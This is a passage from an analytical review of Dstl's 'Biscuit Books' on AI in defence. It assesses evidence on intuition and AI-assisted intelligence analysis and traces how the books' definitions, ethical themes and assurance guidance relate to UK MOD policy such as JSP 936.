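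Dstl's examples of good intuition are fire-fighters, racing drivers and surgeons, who generally meet both conditions, but analysts often don't. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that put intelligence analysts, along with stockbrokers and court judges, among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly. It put photo interpreters among those with real expertise. That fits the difference between puzzles and mysteries fairly well, since an interpreter who identifies a tank has some chance of finding out whether it was one. Kahneman and Klein consider intuition hopeless for long-term political forecasts, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. Dstl's ten-year foreign policy question requires this sort of forecast.

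The book's weak point is its claim that intuition is valuable where the right answer is unknowable. Intuition may well be all that an analyst has, but analysts who never learn the right answer get no feedback, so they have had no chance to become good at the task. Dstl tells a story about a sailor who follows clues to a secret beach and lands somewhere, with nobody there to say whether it is the right place. The story is meant to show that talking about bias is little use without a way of knowing the truth, but for the same reason the sailor won't improve with experience.

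Algorithms don't always do better than people. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which algorithms did better in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. They add that building such an algorithm requires many similar cases and a reliable measure of success, which a one-off crisis doesn't provide. They also support Dstl's view that intuition and careful reasoning aren't opposites. A fire commander, for example, uses both when imagining an action before taking it.

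Their article includes a technique that would have suited the book, the "premortem". A team imagines that its plan has already failed disastrously, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. This uses the members' experience without relying on their confidence.

### Eight principles

Dstl ends its main text with eight principles, which fall into three groups. The first group is about understanding the work before changing it, by starting "knowledge work", talking to systems experts and defining the flow of tasks. Dstl wants planners to ask what would distort their knowledge, whether somebody produced the data to meet a target, and what political views their software suppliers hold. It also wants them to find out whether the person paying is a visionary or just wants "a faster horse", and to map the old computer systems underneath the new ones.

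Dstl suggests studying the flow of tasks with cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for finding the cues behind expert judgements. Kahneman and Klein describe its use with nurses who could spot dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses were relying on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) reports interviews of this type with six analysts in Defence Intelligence.

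The next group concerns the users, and covers teaching analysts to help themselves and making systems transparent enough to trust. Dstl thinks analysts should help choose the measures of success. It also expects them to check an AI's answer against other sources, and so learn about the system as well as the world. Crime analysts did this in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), moving freely between a new AI tool and their usual sources. They also noticed that one of the tool's charts displayed incorrect data.

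Dstl worries mostly that people will trust AI too little, leaving systems worth millions unused. An experiment in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives this worry some support. AI help raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. But too much trust is also dangerous. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that confident language and well-structured arguments make it hard to judge whether an AI understands its subject. Because of the black-box problem, analysts often can't find out by examining how the system works. Transparency is therefore most useful when it helps them decide which answers to reject.

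The last group, on evaluation, covers research ethics, the TLX, and experiments in realistic settings. Dstl recommends trying a tool with real users, listening to them, changing the tool and trying again. This is a good way to find faults quickly but a poor way to establish that the tool improves judgement, because users may like a tool that helps them reach wrong conclusions faster.

### Whether AI help improves judgement

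A German experiment shows that a randomised test is feasible even with few people. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested 29 soldiers who were taking a master's course in intelligence. The soldiers had half an hour to analyse the 2017 poison gas attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions, summarised articles and labelled names and places, while the other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search.

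In Nitzl and colleagues' trial, the AI group scored an average of 18.2 points on the main part of the task and the other group 11.5. The difference is slightly more than one standard deviation, which is large enough for such a small trial to detect. The benefit came mainly from factual questions, such as how many people the attack had injured. On questions that called for an argument, the AI made no significant difference. The AI group's estimates of probability were somewhat closer to those of experienced analysts.

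The AI search also got two trick questions wrong. When asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed, it gave a wrong answer instead of "none". Nitzl and colleagues explain that the system always finds some passage that could serve as an answer.

This is good evidence that AI helps trainees find facts under time pressure. It is weaker evidence about their judgement, because "correct" meant agreement with seven military experts, who may have been wrong. One of the researchers also works for an AI company, Aleph Alpha. The experiment doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that AI saves time. They base it on the experts taking almost four hours, but the experts had no time limit, while the soldiers had to stop after 30 minutes.

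Financial analysts are easier to study than intelligence analysts, because anyone can later check their forecasts of company earnings. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined what happened after the data provider FactSet added an AI platform in December 2023. Reports that cited FactSet came to use 26% more distinct sources and appeared sooner, but their forecasts became relatively less accurate. The decline was concentrated among analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or several forecasts to revise on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information did not get worse, which suggests that the analysts had more material than they could process. Xue and colleagues could see only who cited FactSet, not who used its AI, so their study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. The result should still concern Dstl, because its case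 for AI is that analysts already have too much information.

Forecasting offers a partial way to measure progress on mysteries. Nobody can yet score a prediction about foreign policy in ten years, but a manager can ask analysts questions such as whether a government will sign a certain treaty by June, then check how often the events they rated 80% likely happen. *AI-augmented predictions* (2025) reported an experiment with 991 participants in which AI assistants improved the accuracy of such forecasts by 24% to 28%. By July 2026, several AI systems on ForecastBench, which compares machine and human forecasts, were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In 2023 Dstl presented judgement as something that machines struggle to reproduce, but this is no longer true for forecasting questions with a clear outcome.

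## Who used the books, and what reached Ministry of Defence policy

Dstl is clearer about whom it wrote the books for than about who read them. Data scientists at its AI Lab wrote the 2020 volume for what Dstl calls "our customers". Dstl's page for the whole series gives no download figures, so outsiders can't tell from it how many people read each book. Dstl presumably still expected an audience in 2025, when it issued the web edition of the first book.

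The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee the use of AI in 17 defence organisations. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The central resources it lists are a digital-skills programme and a set of AI ethics playing cards that Dstl helped to make. It doesn't list a Biscuit Book, though some organisations may use one in their own courses.

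Influence on policy is easier to trace, because anyone can search published documents for citations and borrowed wording.

### Four words in the 2022 strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) twice defines AI by reference to "human or biological intelligence". Dstl had used the same four words in its Biscuit Books, while the government's National AI Strategy of September 2021 had only "human intelligence". The British Army (2023) went back to the national wording in its approach to AI, as did the Ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive known as JSP 936.

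| Source | What AI is | Whose intelligence the tasks normally require |
|---|---|---|
| Dstl, 2019 to 2021 | Theories and techniques | "human or biological" |
| National AI Strategy, 2021 | Machines, especially ones that learn from data | "human" |
| Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | A family of general-purpose technologies, especially where machines learn from data | "human or biological" |
| British Army, 2023 | Machines, especially ones that learn from data | "human" |
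| JSP 936, 2024 | Machines, especially ones that learn from data | "human" |

The 2022 definition looks like the national one with "or biological" added. The addition widens it slightly to include a machine that sniffs out explosives like a dog, or drones that flock like starlings, although no person can do either unaided. The drafters gave no source for the phrase.

They may well have taken the phrase from Dstl, but a box on the same page is some evidence that they weren't working from a Biscuit Book. The box credits its definitions of machine learning and data science to the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute. The first Biscuit Book defines both terms, so somebody copying from it would hardly have needed to look elsewhere. A Dstl scientist who commented on a draft could have supplied the phrase instead.

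The source of the British Army's definition of AI is much easier to establish. A footnote in the Army's paper credits the National AI Strategy, though the Army's version adds a stray "and", describing machines that learn "from data and how to do those tasks". The paper does not refer to any Biscuit Book.

A project team can't work out from any of these definitions, including Dstl's, whether the rules apply to its software. The MOD therefore added examples to JSP 936, which are more useful to a buyer than the definitions. Software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures is in scope, as is a large language model used for human resources. Predictive text on a phone is out of scope, and so is an office assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot if little depends on what it writes.

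### Five principles with another origin

The MOD published its five ethical principles alongside the strategy, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). They are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Dstl took the five ethical themes in the 2021 Biscuit Book from a 2019 survey of published AI guidelines. The themes are transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy.

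The Dstl and MOD lists overlap, as most lists of AI principles do. The MOD's "understanding" is close to Dstl's "transparency", and its "bias and harm mitigation" covers much of "fairness" and "non-maleficence". But the one word they share, "responsibility", has a different meaning in each. Dstl used it to mean consulting the people affected and planning for the long term, while the MOD uses it to mean that identifiable humans must answer for what a system does. The MOD's five principles omit privacy, and Dstl's omit reliability.

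A more likely source of the principles is the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which the MOD set up in 2021. Its members came from defence, universities, industry and civil society, and included some critics. The MOD says the panel was "instrumental" in developing the principles.

### JSP 936 beside the 2021 book

The assurance book had most to offer JSP 936, because that directive turns the five principles into instructions for engineers. The MOD released JSP 936 publicly in November 2024, but the Army was already referring to a draft in October 2023. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that the MOD had recently released the directive internally. Its drafters therefore had years to read the 2021 book, but only a few months to read the 2023 one before the Army mentioned their draft.

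None of the 13 works in JSP 936's reference list is a Biscuit Book. For human-machine teaming, the directive lists a 2018 MOD publication. However, every layer of assurance in the 2021 Biscuit Book has a counterpart among the directive's mandatory duties.

| Layer in the 2021 book | An example of what teams must do under JSP 936 |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Look for hazards that the use of AI introduces |
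| Computing hardware | Analyse any differences between the test system and the final one |
| Data | Keep separate data sets, and record where the data came from |
| Algorithm | Justify the software libraries used to develop it, and check their output |
| Integration | Design the architecture to guard against known ways of failing |
| System | Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the intended conditions |
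| System-of-systems | Consider failures that spread from one system to another |
| Adversaries | Analyse likely threats, including to the supply chain |
| Law and ethics | Take legal advice and assess ethical risks from the start |

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any thorough account of AI assurance would have to cover data, hardware and attackers. The MOD also arranged the material differently, following a project from planning to use and modification instead of working outwards from the algorithm.

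Some passages in the Dstl and MOD texts are closer. Both explain that machine learning breaks the chain from a requirement to the code, and both describe verification as building the thing right and validation as building the right thing. Both also begin a warning against over-fitting with "It can be tempting to".

Most of this was already in common use. Aviation engineers had long divided software requirements into high-level and low-level ones, as the MOD does, and the American software engineer Barry Boehm was using the questions about building things right by the 1980s. The shared opening of the warning is harder to explain that way, but it is only five ordinary words and could easily be a coincidence.

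The MOD wants training data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A footnote in JSP 936 cites a different source for these properties, the survey by Ashmore and colleagues, which Dstl also used for its 2021 book. To balance the data, developers may need to include more pictures of a rare type of vehicle than its frequency would justify, or the model may never learn to recognise it. Accuracy includes using the same kind of sensor in training as in service. Dstl's book has no list as compact as this, so the MOD's drafters evidently used the survey directly.

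In other places the MOD's usage conflicts with Dstl's. The first Biscuit Book has training, validation and test sets, used in that order. The MOD calls its three sets training, test and verification data. Developers use the MOD's "test data" to judge when they have trained the model enough, as they would use the Biscuit Book's validation set, and a separate team uses the verification data for the final check. A buyer who is told that a model is 95% accurate "on the test data" therefore needs to ask whose terms the supplier is using, because the figure may come from the final check (Dstl's meaning) or from a check made during training (the MOD's).

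The MOD also recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible. This improves on the first book's advice, which does not protect against biased data collection.

Dstl and the MOD also differ over attackers. Dstl counts hostile inputs as part of the operational domain, while the MOD says enemy action may push a system outside its "operational design domain", the conditions its engineers designed it for. Both want such inputs tested, but using the two vocabularies together in a contract would leave a gap in it or cause a dispute.

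The MOD didn't need Dstl's definition of autonomy, because much of the wording in JSP 936 was already in the MOD's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, two years before the first Biscuit Book. JSP 936 describes an autonomous system as one that can decide on a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight, although its individual actions may not be predictable.

### What the MOD can require in a directive

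Dstl can only make recommendations, while the MOD sets rules for its staff in JSP 936. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice that teams ought to follow as far as they can. The rules cover work on AI from early research to disposal, and teams that buy AI must hold it to the same standard as AI developed within the MOD.

The most important difference is that named people have to make decisions. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send the MOD's second most senior civil servant an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence an auditor could check. Every use of AI needs an ethical risk rating, based on the risk that remains after safeguards. Moderate risks stay with the organisation, while critical ones go to the same civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. If the risks become unacceptable,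 development or use must stop.

Dstl had recommended non-AI safety controls where developers couldn't make their case. The MOD goes further in JSP 936. It accepts that vague requirements, complexity and unpredictable behaviour will sometimes make assurance too uncertain, and forbids the use of AI in those cases.

Dstl's question "how much is enough?" still has no general answer. The MOD declined to provide a scale of dependability and left risk owners to judge whether the evidence suits the system's importance. It does offer a possible benchmark, that AI should be no riskier than whatever it replaces. To take an example that is not from the directive, suppose that human planners choose a dangerous route once in 200 attempts. By the same arithmetic as for the 2021 book, an AI planner would need to complete about 600 independent test routes without a dangerous one to give 95% confidence that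 it was no worse. Someone would also have to measure how often the human planners choose a dangerous route, which may be harder than testing the AI.

The directive is less strict than its wording suggests. In a cover note, the MOD says it is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still unfinished. Teams that can't yet comply must assess the extra risk and should plan how they will comply. A "must" in JSP 936 therefore doesn't prove that teams have met the requirement.

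The second part of the directive, which contains the guidance, was not ready in November 2024. It includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. The UK Ministry of Defence says ethical problems can create new risks and can also increase or reduce familiar ones, such as risks to safety, money and reputation. The toolkit isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether it draws on the Biscuit Books.

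### The paragraph the MOD copied

The clearest evidence of influence is in the officers' report of October 2025. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence explains assurance by repeating, almost word for word, three sentences from the foreword of the 2021 Biscuit Book. These sentences define assurance and warn against using a system too soon or too late. The report then names the book and links to it for "a more detailed overview".

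The MOD left out Dstl's statement that the evidence often comes from different parties, though this is a useful reminder that the supplier shouldn't provide all of it. The MOD also changed "sufficient assurance" to "appropriate assurance", which is less likely to make the reader ask how much assurance is enough.

This proves that somebody at the MOD used the book and still thought well of it after four years. The book may not have changed what the MOD requires, because the passage is part of an explanation of terms, and the duties it accompanies had already been in JSP 936 for almost a year.

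The report also shows why a simple book could still be useful. The officers' greatest difficulty was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people, and in most of their statements they noted that the wider workforce needed a basic understanding of AI. A Biscuit Book can help a project manager follow an assurance meeting, but it can't make up for the shortage of engineers qualified to run one.

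### Dstl's other routes into policy

Dstl is part of the MOD, so it can reach the ministry's policy staff without the Biscuit Books. It is one of the 17 organisations with a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and these officers work with the MOD's AI policy unit. Its researchers also publish academic work, and the Ashmore survey shows how such work can end up in a directive. If Dstl's experts advised on JSP 936 directly, its resemblance to the 2021 book and the lack of a citation would both be unsurprising.

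Expert advice and shared engineering practice explain the likeness between JSP 936 and the Biscuit Book better than direct borrowing does. The phrase in the 2022 strategy could have come from a book or a colleague, and only the drafts and comments could show which. The 2025 report is the only one of these documents in which the MOD acknowledges drawing on the Biscuit Books.

### Policy in 2026

Early in 2026 the MOD's Defence AI Centre published the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which is more detailed than the Biscuit Books. The lawyer Whittaker summarises it for suppliers in *AI and Defence*, but doesn't mention the Biscuit Books. The handbook has templates for "model cards", which briefly record a model's purpose, performance and limitations, and "system cards", which do the same for the whole system around the model. It also has assurance checklists and a map of who should pass a problem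 to whom. A supplier preparing evidence for the MOD will get more from these templates than from Dstl's chapters, though someone new to assurance cases may want to read the chapters first.

Senior leaders' tone on AI has also changed. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter dated 10 June, the then Defence Secretary John Healey and four senior leaders told staff to be bold and to move away from "scepticism and occasional use". They announced a taskforce to speed up AI for intelligence, planning, operations in contested environments and drone swarms, and promised a new strategic approach. The letter neither defines AI nor mentions a Biscuit Book. Cole and Wilkinson write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that a new government has since "doubled down" on these ambitions.

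In the letter, the UK Ministry of Defence promises to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". This aim is difficult to reconcile with the 2021 book, in which Dstl explained that tests mainly give confidence in one combination of algorithm, data and hardware. A fast central service could still be valuable for rejecting poor models early, but a model that passed would need further testing on the vehicle or headquarters network where it would be used, and with the people who would have to rely on it.
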